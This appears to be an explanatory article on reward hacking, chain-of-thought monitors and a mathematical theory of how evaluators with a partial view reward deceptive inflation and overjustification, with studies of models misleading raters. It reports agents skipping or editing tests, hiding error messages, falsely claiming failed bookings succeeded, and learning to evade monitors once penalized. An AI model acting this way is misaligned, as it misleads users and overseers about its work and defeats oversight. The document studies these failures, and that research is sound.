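# Training against chain-of-thought monitors, seen as evaluators with a partial view

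## Reasoning models, reward hacking and the evaluators that score them

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually a second language model, that reads the text a reasoning model writes while working out an answer and flags signs of misbehaviour. AI developers use these monitors to find out what their models are doing. They can also use them in training, by reducing a model's reward whenever the monitor flags something, but the model may then keep the behaviour and drop only the text that revealed it. Human raters have misjudged the work of AI systems in ways that look similar, and a mathematical theory published in 2024 describes how training can lead a model to exploit a rater who sees only part of its work. Whether the theory also covers automated monitors depends on what information each evaluator gets and how training uses the verdict.

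### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts. In each attempt, called an episode, the system observes its situation, acts, observes the result and acts again until the attempt ends. The rule that determines the next action is the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model in its current state. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to what happened, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Training changes the policy so that episodes with a high return become more likely.

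*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of how this works in a language model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had its model attempt each question 16 times. The algorithm then computed an "advantage" for each attempt, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If one of those four attempts got its 1 through a trick, its advantage is also about +1.7, because the calculation uses only the rewards and so can't distinguish the trick from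 an honest solution.

So a great deal hangs on where the number comes from. In mathematics a program can compare the answer with a known solution. Other goals are easy to recognize and hard to write down as a formula, and for these Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement. A person watched two video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it predicts for the two clips, the assumed probability that the person prefers the first is

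exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

so that a lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 88%. The policy trained to maximize the predicted reward, and clips of its newer behaviour went back to the person for further comparisons.

The method takes little human time because the person sees only a small part of what the policy does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which presents the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 human judgements. These took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The method came to be known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers later adopted it to train chatbots.

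The same project produced an early case of a misled evaluator. In one simulation, a policy was trained to grasp an object with a robot hand, and raters judged its attempts on video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the flat image, and raters approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

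Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, trace the mistake to a false belief. The raters rightly wanted a grasp, but wrongly thought they had seen one. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors favour no particular behaviour and average out over many comparisons, but errors caused by the camera angle favour the same behaviour every time, so the policy learns to produce more of it. This can happen without the policy having any notion of a camera or a rater, as long as some early attempts happen to look like grasps and score well.

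### Models that write out their reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before it gives its answer. Guo and colleagues required their first such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers. They rewarded correct answers and correct formatting but did not score the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's average accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. When a reasoning model works as an agent with tools such as a file editor, it reasons before acting, then reasons again about the result.

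*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought can reveal something about what the model is going to do. The first is necessity, because some calculations can't be done without writing. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers each time they produce a piece of text. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. The second reason is propensity, since models often write out their plans even when they don't need to. Propensity is the weaker reason, because training could remove the habit without making the model less capable.

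If a reasoning model's reward depends only on the outcome, its chain of thought is under no direct pressure to look good. It can therefore contain things that training has removed from the final answers, including an open plan to cheat. For this reason, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it would not train user preferences or compliance with its policies into the chain of thought, which it hoped to monitor later. Even so, Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest takes place in the model's internal activations.

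### Passing the tests without fixing the program

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an agent that received an unfinished code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code and compares the result with the expected one. The intended solution was to write the missing code. The agent instead added a function to the test configuration that skipped every test before it ran, and wrote in its chain of thought, "This should skip all tests." No test could then fail, although the code was still missing.

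Cheating of this sort is common. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that modified the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score, often successfully. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also describes agents that hard-code solutions to the tests, so the program returns the expected outputs without computing them.

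It is hard to say how common cheating is, because the measured rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, on which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated with a probability of 11% and Grok with 78%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 4.1% for the same Claude model on a different set of tests, by the security company Gray Swan. The rates on those tests ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

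### What each evaluator can and cannot see

A human rater can apply standards that nobody has written down, and may notice a kind of fault that no one expected, but is limited by viewpoint, time and skill. The 2017 raters averaged three to five seconds per comparison and knew only what the clips showed. Large pieces of software are also hard for people to judge, even when all of the code is open to inspection. OpenAI considers it impractical, perhaps impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines written by a better programmer.

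A test suite can score every episode by the same criterion. Guo and colleagues chose fixed rules and predefined test cases over learned reward models for their reasoning tasks, because they had observed that policies learn to exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. But a test suite checks only whether certain inputs lead to certain outputs. It doesn't show how the program handles other inputs or how it arrives at its results. If the agent can edit the test files, a pass doesn't even show that the original tests ran. Developers can partly address these limits with held-out tests that the agent cannot access, since a program that merely repeats the known answers will usually fail them.

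The third evaluator is a language model that reads transcripts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this arrangement as common and notes that the monitor may review the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. OpenAI compared a monitor that read only actions, such as code changes and commands, with one that also read the chain of thought, and the second caught far more reward hacking. A plan to skip the tests is easier to recognize when the agent states it in its chain of thought than when the monitor has to infer it from code. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought has no direct evidence of what the agent did to the files, and no transcript monitor can read reasoning that the agent never writes out.

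A language model monitor can be good at detecting cheating in the material it sees. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents problems on which cheating was easy and compared three ways of detecting it: held-out tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests gave only minimal improvement over it. The restriction to unambiguous cases matters because an agent under pressure from a judge has an incentive to produce ambiguous ones. The monitor is also more vulnerable than the test suite, because its evidence is largely prose written by the policy it is evaluating.

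### Watching a model and rewarding it

Developers can use the same monitor in two ways. In the first, the monitor reads episodes and raises flags, and people or software respond by blocking an action, looking more closely or repairing a faulty task. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors in this way during training, evaluation and deployment. In one training run, OpenAI had the language model GPT-4o monitor a reasoning model, without using the monitor's verdicts in the reward. The reasoning model discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of the training environments. Staff noticed each hack and repaired the bugs behind it, and the hacking rate fell.

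Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, partly on scores from two reward models that saw different parts of its output. The helpfulness model assessed only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model assessed the reasoning too. They used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because they had found that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

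A monitor that is kept out of the training reward can still influence which behavior survives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a user who reruns an agent until the monitor raises no flag is selecting for attempts that get past the monitor, even though no training takes place. Suppose an agent cheats in half of its attempts, and a monitor flags 90% of the cheating and none of the honest work. Out of 100 attempts, the user accepts 55, of which five are cheats. The share of cheating falls from 50% to about 9%, but the monitor flags none of the cheating that remains. Korbak and colleagues describe a slower version of this effect. If developers keep repairing training tasks to remove the hacks that monitors find, the hacks that survive over many training runs may be those that leave no trace in the text.

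Unlike such filtering, training changes the policy that produces the next attempts, so a cheat that the monitor misses earns a high reward and becomes more frequent. In 2025, OpenAI lowered an agent's reward whenever a chain-of-thought monitor flagged cheating. The agent cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe this as a wider pattern in which models that developers penalize for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

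This case resembles the robot hand in that an evaluator with a limited view approved of something it should have rejected, and training produced more of it. But the raters in 2017 were the only source of reward and misjudged a physical scene, whereas OpenAI's monitor added a penalty to a test-based reward and read text that the agent itself had written. It is unclear whether a model that hides its intent from an automated monitor is doing the same thing as a model that misleads a human rater, and for the same reason. The answer matters in practice because the remedy for the robot hand was a better view of the scene, and it is far from obvious what the equivalent would be for a reader of chains of thought.

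## How an evaluator with a partial view comes to reward good appearances

Raters approved of the robot hand because they judged the scene from a flat image. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of reward learning in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the episode by that belief. In its main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer while the user sees only a log file.

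### From states to apparent return

In the model, a state is a complete description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as "drivers installed, nothing else attempted". The agent's actions lead from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. Each state has a reward, which represents everything the evaluator cares about, and the true return G of an episode is the sum of the rewards of the states it passes through. Later rewards can count for less, but in the examples below they count in full. J(π) is the average of G over the episodes that a policy π produces. A policy is truly optimal if no other policy has a higher J.

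The policy has access to the full state, but the evaluator does not. An observation function O turns each state into whatever shows of it, and two different states can look the same. From the observations the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to every sequence of states that might lie behind them. The belief doesn't have to be a sensible one, since the main results hold for any probabilities that add up to 1. The apparent return of an episode s is then the return the evaluator expects, given what the episode looked like:

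G_obs(s) = the sum, over all possible episodes s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

Suppose the agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The log shows that the agent installed the drivers but contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a true return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed, and suppressed the error message, for a true return of −5. An evaluator who finds both equally likely gives the episode an apparent return of −2. Because the log is the same in both cases, the evaluator gives −2 in both, which is too low if the agent stopped and too high if it hid a failure.

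### What standard reward learning recovers

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator compares pairs of episodes and tends to prefer the one with the higher apparent return. The probability of preferring s to s′ is

P(s over s′) = σ(β · (G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The number β measures how consistent the evaluator is. When β = 1, this is the formula Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips, except that the evaluator's expectation replaces the real value.

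A standard learning algorithm ignores this substitution. It treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, and looks for the return function that best explains them. With unlimited comparisons it can estimate each choice probability exactly and then undo σ:

(1/β) · log [P(s over s′) / P(s′ over s)] = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′).

If s′ stays fixed and s varies, this gives G_obs for every episode, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. If the evaluator had seen the full states, the same calculation would have given G.

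In the installation example, when CUDA fails and the log reports the error, the episode's true and apparent returns are both −4. An episode with the quiet log appears two points better, so with β = 1 the evaluator prefers it 88% of the time. The algorithm infers from this preference that the episode was worth two points more. If the agent hid a failure, the episode was worth one point less.

Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs. Lang and colleagues note that direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, leads to the same result because its implicit return function is also G_obs.

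Another of their examples shows that the problem can arise however the evaluator chooses. An agent has three actions, a, b and c. The results of b and c look identical, while the result of a looks different, and c occasionally misfires and produces a's result. Whatever the evaluator chooses, the learned reward must be the same for the results of b and c. If it is higher than the reward for a, the best action is b, which never misfires. If it is lower, the best action is a. No pattern of choices makes c the single best action, even when c is what the evaluator wants most.

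The derivation depends on an algorithm that fits only the choices. Lang and Forré point out that research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from the judgements of a weaker supervisor, starts from the same faulty data. Researchers hope that the strong model's built-in tendencies will steer it towards G anyway, since nothing in the comparisons would.

### Overestimation, underestimation and two failure modes

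For a single episode, the overestimation error E+ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E− is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. With the quiet log above, a hidden failure has an E+ of 3 and an E− of 0, while stopping after the drivers has an E+ of 0 and an E− of 3. Averaging each error over a policy's episodes gives E+(π) and E−(π).

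A policy that raises either average leaves the evaluator less accurate, and one that lowers either average leaves the evaluator better informed. But only two of these four changes help a policy that trains for apparent return, namely more overestimation and less underestimation. Lang and colleagues define a failure mode for each, always by comparison with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E+(π) than the reference policy, and also a higher J_obs.
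- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E−(π) than the reference policy, and also a lower J.

The two changes have different extra conditions because they are not equally bad. Overestimation is harmful in itself, and the higher J_obs shows that the policy benefits from it. Correcting an evaluator's underestimate of the work is normally welcome, and is a fault only when it does more harm than good.

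In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, one of the paper's co-authors illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child cleaning the house. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is engaging in deceptive inflation. A child who carries the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents can see the cleaning, is overjustifying. The detour takes extra time and disturbs the parents, who are trying to watch television. Emmons contrasts this with costly signalling in economics, where the burden of the signal falls on the sender. In his example it falls on the parents, while the child gains their approval.

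A policy can be deceptive under this definition without knowing or intending anything, though the word suggests otherwise. Emmons describes a trial-and-error notion of deception, in which a policy counts as deceptive if it arrives at behaviour that gives people worse beliefs and earns it more reward, whether or not it can represent anyone's beliefs. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that whether a policy counts as deceptive can then depend on how bad the evaluator is at forming true beliefs. Emmons illustrated the difficulty with a robot that only opens a refrigerator door, from which a person with very poor judgement concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He answered that the definition fits ordinary usage best when the policy is the product of training, since training would favour opening the door only if it earned approval. This is a fair answer for trained policies, but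 it relies on how they were produced, which the definition leaves out.

The choice of reference policy matters just as much. Emmons gives the example of a telephone book. An agent that stands still leaves a person knowing less than an agent that reads the names aloud, but it would be odd to call standing still deceptive. Measuring error in beliefs about the return, rather than in all beliefs, excludes facts the person doesn't care about. Comparing the policy with a truly optimal one means it doesn't have to teach the person as much as possible. However, a policy can then cause false beliefs and still not count as deceptive, provided that the truly optimal policy causes at least as much overestimation.

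### The theorem

The central result, Theorem 4.5, compares a truly optimal policy, π*, that does not have the highest possible J_obs with a policy, π_obs, that does but is not truly optimal. If observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always looks the same, a policy that is optimal under standard reward learning maximizes J_obs. By the theorem, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

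The proof begins with a single episode. Whichever of G_obs and G is larger, E+ − E− equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero and the other is the gap. Averaging over the episodes of any policy π gives

E+(π) − E−(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

By assumption, π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J. The right-hand side is therefore larger for π_obs than for π*, and so is the left-hand side. Rearranged, this says

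[E+(π_obs) − E+(π*)] + [E−(π*) − E−(π_obs)] > 0.

Since the two brackets have a positive sum, at least one of them must be positive. If the first is positive, overestimation has risen, and since J_obs has also risen, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation has fallen, and since J has also fallen, this is overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result quantitatively. If a policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J, then the error for π_obs exceeds the error for π* by at least J(π*) − J(π_obs), the true value lost. The evaluator can therefore prefer a worse policy only if its errors favour that policy by at least as much as the value lost.

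The theorem would fail if an arbitrary policy replaced the true optimum as the reference, as Emmons thought, but the lemma behind it is more general than his answer suggests. The argument above never uses the optimality of π*. It requires only a reference policy that is truly better than the learned one but looks worse, so it also applies to two policies when neither maximizes anything.

The proof follows mostly from the definitions, which limits what the result shows. It establishes what must be true if training goes wrong, but not that training will go wrong. Diagnosing a failure also requires comparing the learned policy with the policy that training passed over, because the evaluator's errors about the learned policy are not enough. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the learned policy is truly optimal although the evaluator overrates it, and others in which it is suboptimal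 although the evaluator underrates it.

### Hidden error messages

The CUDA example shows where the switch to deceptive behaviour occurs. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can attempt the installation with ordinary logging, which records successes and failures, or can append 2>/dev/null, which discards error messages, so that the log shows a success but not a failure. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so these subtract a further r points. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the agent having hidden a failure, and the remaining probability to it never having tried.

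Take an installation that succeeds half the time, a penalty r of 1 and a p_hide of 0.5. The formulas that Lang and colleagues derive then give these values:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | J | J_obs | Average E+ | Average E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| installs CUDA with ordinary logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

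Ordinary logging has the highest true return, but training selects hiding errors because it looks best to the evaluator. Hiding errors raises E+ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5 compared with ordinary logging, which makes it deceptive inflation. It lowers the true return by only half a point, because it changes nothing when the installation works.

The threshold follows from looking at failures alone. A logged failure costs the agent 5 points in the evaluator's eyes. A hidden failure costs p_hide · (5 + r), since the evaluator only suspects it. Hiding therefore looks better whenever

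p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is about 0.83, so the agent still does better by concealing a failure when the evaluator is 80% sure that a quiet log conceals one. A stronger dislike of hidden failures lowers the threshold. With r = 5, the agent does better with ordinary logging whenever the evaluator's suspicion is above 50%.

At the threshold the two policies look equally good, which is why the theorem requires that π* not maximize J_obs. If training then settles on hiding errors, the policy is truly worse and the evaluator overrates it, but its J_obs is no higher than that of ordinary logging, so it meets neither definition. The version of the theorem in the paper's appendix omits this requirement, and its last step also reverses the inequality between the two values of J. The statement in the main text is correct.

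More suspicion does not always help. If the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, it isn't worth attempting, and the optimal policy is to stop after the drivers. But stopping always produces the quiet log, while an attempt with hidden errors produces either the same quiet log or a visible success. As long as success is possible, the hidden attempt therefore looks better than stopping to any evaluator, however suspicious. With a success rate of 10% and r = 1, an evaluator with a p_hide of 0.5 produces an agent that hides its errors, for a true value of −3.4. Raising p_hide to 0.9 produces an agent that makes the attempt with full logging, for a true value of −2.5, when stopping would have been worth 1. The agent with full logging is overjustifying. It attempts an installation that will probably fail, because an honest decision not to try would look like a cover-up.

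### Verbose logging

In the companion example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Default logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. Verbose logging also records successes, in a long printout that the evaluator would prefer not to see. A successful NumPy installation is worth 5 with default logging and 5 − r with verbose logging, and a failed one is worth −1, all relative to stopping after Python. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the evaluator assigns probability p_default to the agent having installed it successfully with default logging.

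With a success rate of 50% and r = 1, the values are:

| After installing Python, the agent | J | J_obs if p_default = 0.9 | J_obs if p_default = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The truly best policy, default logging, does not win in either column. It cannot win for any belief, since stopping always yields the quiet log that default logging yields only when the installation works. The contest is between stopping, which appears to be worth 5 · p_default, and verbose logging, which both appears to be and is worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p), where p is the success rate. They are equal at

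p_default = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5,

which is 0.3 for the numbers in the table. A trusting evaluator, above the threshold, gets an agent that skips the work and takes credit for it. A sceptical evaluator gets an agent that prints pages of unwanted output to prove that it did the job. The latter is overjustification as one would expect it to look: relative to default logging, the average underestimation falls from 2.25 to 0, and the true value falls from 2 to 1.5.

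In the paper's table, the trusting case counts as both failure modes. It is deceptive inflation because E+ rises from 0 to 4.5, and overjustification because E− falls from 0.25 to 0 and J falls too. E− falls because the evaluator slightly underrates each quiet success under default logging, and an agent that never installs NumPy has no successes to underrate. This agent does nothing to justify itself, but the definitions sort policies by the change in average error, which usually but not always matches the behaviour their names suggest.

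Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds in simulation. They computed a synthetic evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of episodes, fitted a reward model to them over 113,400 updates, and calculated the best policy for the fitted reward. They kept the success rate at 50% and varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent chose verbose logging instead of skipping the installation as predicted.

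The paper doesn't explain these four cases, but a plausible reason is that the reward model in the simulations assigned a value to each state and added the values up, whereas the derivation allows the learned return to be any function of the whole episode. In the CUDA example, a sum of state values can reproduce G_obs exactly. In the NumPy example it can't, because the evaluator's optimism adds to the value of stopping after Python but not to the value of an episode in which Python works and NumPy visibly fails. A compromise between the two would make stopping look slightly less attractive than G_obs does, and all four errors are in that direction. No person took part in these simulations, so they confirm only that the algorithm behaves as the algebra predicts when the evaluator behaves as the model assumes.

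### What the theory assumes

The step from preferences to G_obs requires deterministic observations. If the same state can look different at different times, the observed choice frequencies are averages over several possible views, and applying the inverse of σ to an average does not give the average of the apparent returns. The link between the errors and J_obs − J still holds, because it follows from the definitions alone. So if some other training method maximized J_obs under random observations, the two failure modes would still be the only ways for a worse policy to be chosen over a better one.

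The belief B is also fixed. It depends on what the evaluator sees, not on which policy produced the episode, which is why hiding error messages gets rewarded. Once an agent always attempts CUDA and always hides errors, every quiet log comes from a failed attempt. An evaluator who knew this would set p_hide to 1, and the apparent value of hiding would drop from 4.5 to its true value of 3, below ordinary logging. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that J_obs equals J for every policy if the evaluator knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly from them. They call this case unrealistic. Real evaluators presumably lie somewhere in between, since they can become more suspicious during training, but the theory doesn't cover evaluators who learn.

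Observations depend on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions. Lang and colleagues chose this restriction to set aside the additional problem of an AI system that simply tells people how its actions turned out, such as one that manages someone's money and reports gains while the assets are losing value. Observations can still reflect actions indirectly, because a state can include the traces that an action leaves behind. In the CUDA example, a logged failure and a hidden failure are separate states, although the installation has failed in the same way in both. Li and colleagues drop the restriction and let the observation depend on the entire record of states and actions, and their inequality still holds.

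The theorem also describes the end point of training, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximizes the reward it has learned. A policy that stops short of this may never find a way to exploit the evaluator's partial view, but an optimal policy will exploit any gap that raises its score, including gaps that hide bad luck. In one of the paper's examples, an episode sometimes starts, through no action of the agent, in a bad state that looks the same as a harmless one. The policy with the highest J_obs gives up a reward it could have collected, because collecting it would reveal how the episode began.

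The evaluator in the model is one person with stable values who computes an expected return by weighing every possible sequence of states by its probability. Lang and colleagues concede that nobody does this, and that in a complex environment people form beliefs about a few relevant features at most. They regard the assumption as generous and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. That is a reasonable guess for careless or hurried evaluators, though they cannot establish it from the model. A person who distrusts quiet logs on principle, or who asks to see the machine, also departs from the model, and may be harder to mislead than the evaluator it describes.

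## Experiments in which human raters were misled

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on a synthetic evaluator. A test on people has to measure how good the work is and how good raters think it is, both before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made a much-cited attempt in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), recruiting 45 raters for about 150 hours of evaluation.

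### Too little time to check

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The raters had the passage, the question and the argument, and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answer came from several people who read without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and the raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests. The full set of unit tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was actually correct.

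Wen and colleagues computed the reward automatically instead of asking the raters for it. For reading, they used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on human verdicts on such arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Passing those two tests correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

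After training, raters approved of more outputs in all three runs, while correctness hardly changed.

| Run | Approval, in points | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Implied E+, in points | Implied E−, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +11 | +5 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +8 | −1 |
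| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14 | 0 |

The last two columns follow from the others. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the average overestimation E+ is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and the average underestimation E− is the share that are correct but rejected. Their sum is the raters' error rate, and E+ minus E− is approval minus correctness. Taking the change in correctness as zero then gives the changes in E+ and E−.

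In the programming run, the entire increase in error was overestimation. Since approval also rose, this is deceptive inflation relative to the model before training. If the programs had only become harder to judge, raters would probably have rejected more good ones too. Greater difficulty may have contributed to the first reading run, where both kinds of error rose. But it does not by itself explain why those raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, since random guessing would be wrong half the time.

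The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes either. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters resorted to testing, and wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but the earlier model's program was the one that failed the rater's first test. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

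As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. So most of the effect came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Raters in the reading task accepted over 40% of the wrong answers even before training, which may be because the models already argued for only one side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied this effect without training any model, by showing people AI answers, half of which were wrong. A larger share of the answers people accepted were wrong when the explanation argued only for the answer than when it also gave the case against.

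Wen and colleagues' raters had access to everything they needed, and had a partial view only because their time was limited. The theory's observation function is fixed, whereas these raters chose what to check, and training favoured outputs that looked good in the places raters usually checked. The theory can still apply if only what a typical rater checks is treated as observed.

### What the reward model had not read

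Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious criticisms of the reading result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. When they checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it judged that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that got the answerable questions right and guessed on the others would score about 57%, so it had little to gain from reading carefully. The reward models never received the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right.

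Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found, and the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. With a newer model, full stories and reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the restored text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This contradicts their claim that the original reward hacking was due entirely to the missing text. The older model or the prompting must also have played a part.

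The critics did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three runs. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues' code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result. In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies have to truncate text, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to read it.

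This reply is more convincing as a defence of the mechanism than of the claim that ordinary training produces it. A reward model that scores arguments about a story it was never given is an extreme case of partial observability. But the policy was missing most of the story too, and the repaired run restored the text to both, so it can't separate the effect of the reward model's missing text from the effect of the policy's. The programming result is better evidence, because the policy received most problems in full and the reward relied on two easy tests, a limitation based on observations of real raters.

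### A failed booking that the user cannot see

Chandna and colleagues accept that training can reward misleading people, and point out that this has happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the user and gave the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a thumbs up or down, and the chatbot was trained on these ratings over several rounds.

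One of their settings resembles the hidden CUDA error example. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool's output and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions the error. During training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead carried on as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. These responses raise the rating by leading the user to overrate a conversation that achieved nothing, which is deceptive inflation.

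The therapy setting fits the theory less well because the user can read the whole conversation. The user wants encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use, and rewards the chatbot for giving it. The theory also assumes an evaluator who judges by stable values, and some people simply reward agreement, so the fit is imperfect even if the later harm is treated as a fact hidden from the user at the time of the rating.

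Even when only 2% of the simulated users in this setting would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users.

The evaluators were language models instructed to imitate human weaknesses, so the experiment is better evidence of how training responds to flawed ratings than of how common such flaws are among people. Williams and colleagues also tested an automated monitor by having GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and discard those it considered harmful. In a variant, they used the discarded conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the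 filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which got past the filter more easily and still avoided a bad rating.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the plainly harmful material, but the chatbot still became consistently harmful after training only on borderline conversations that the filter had let through. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

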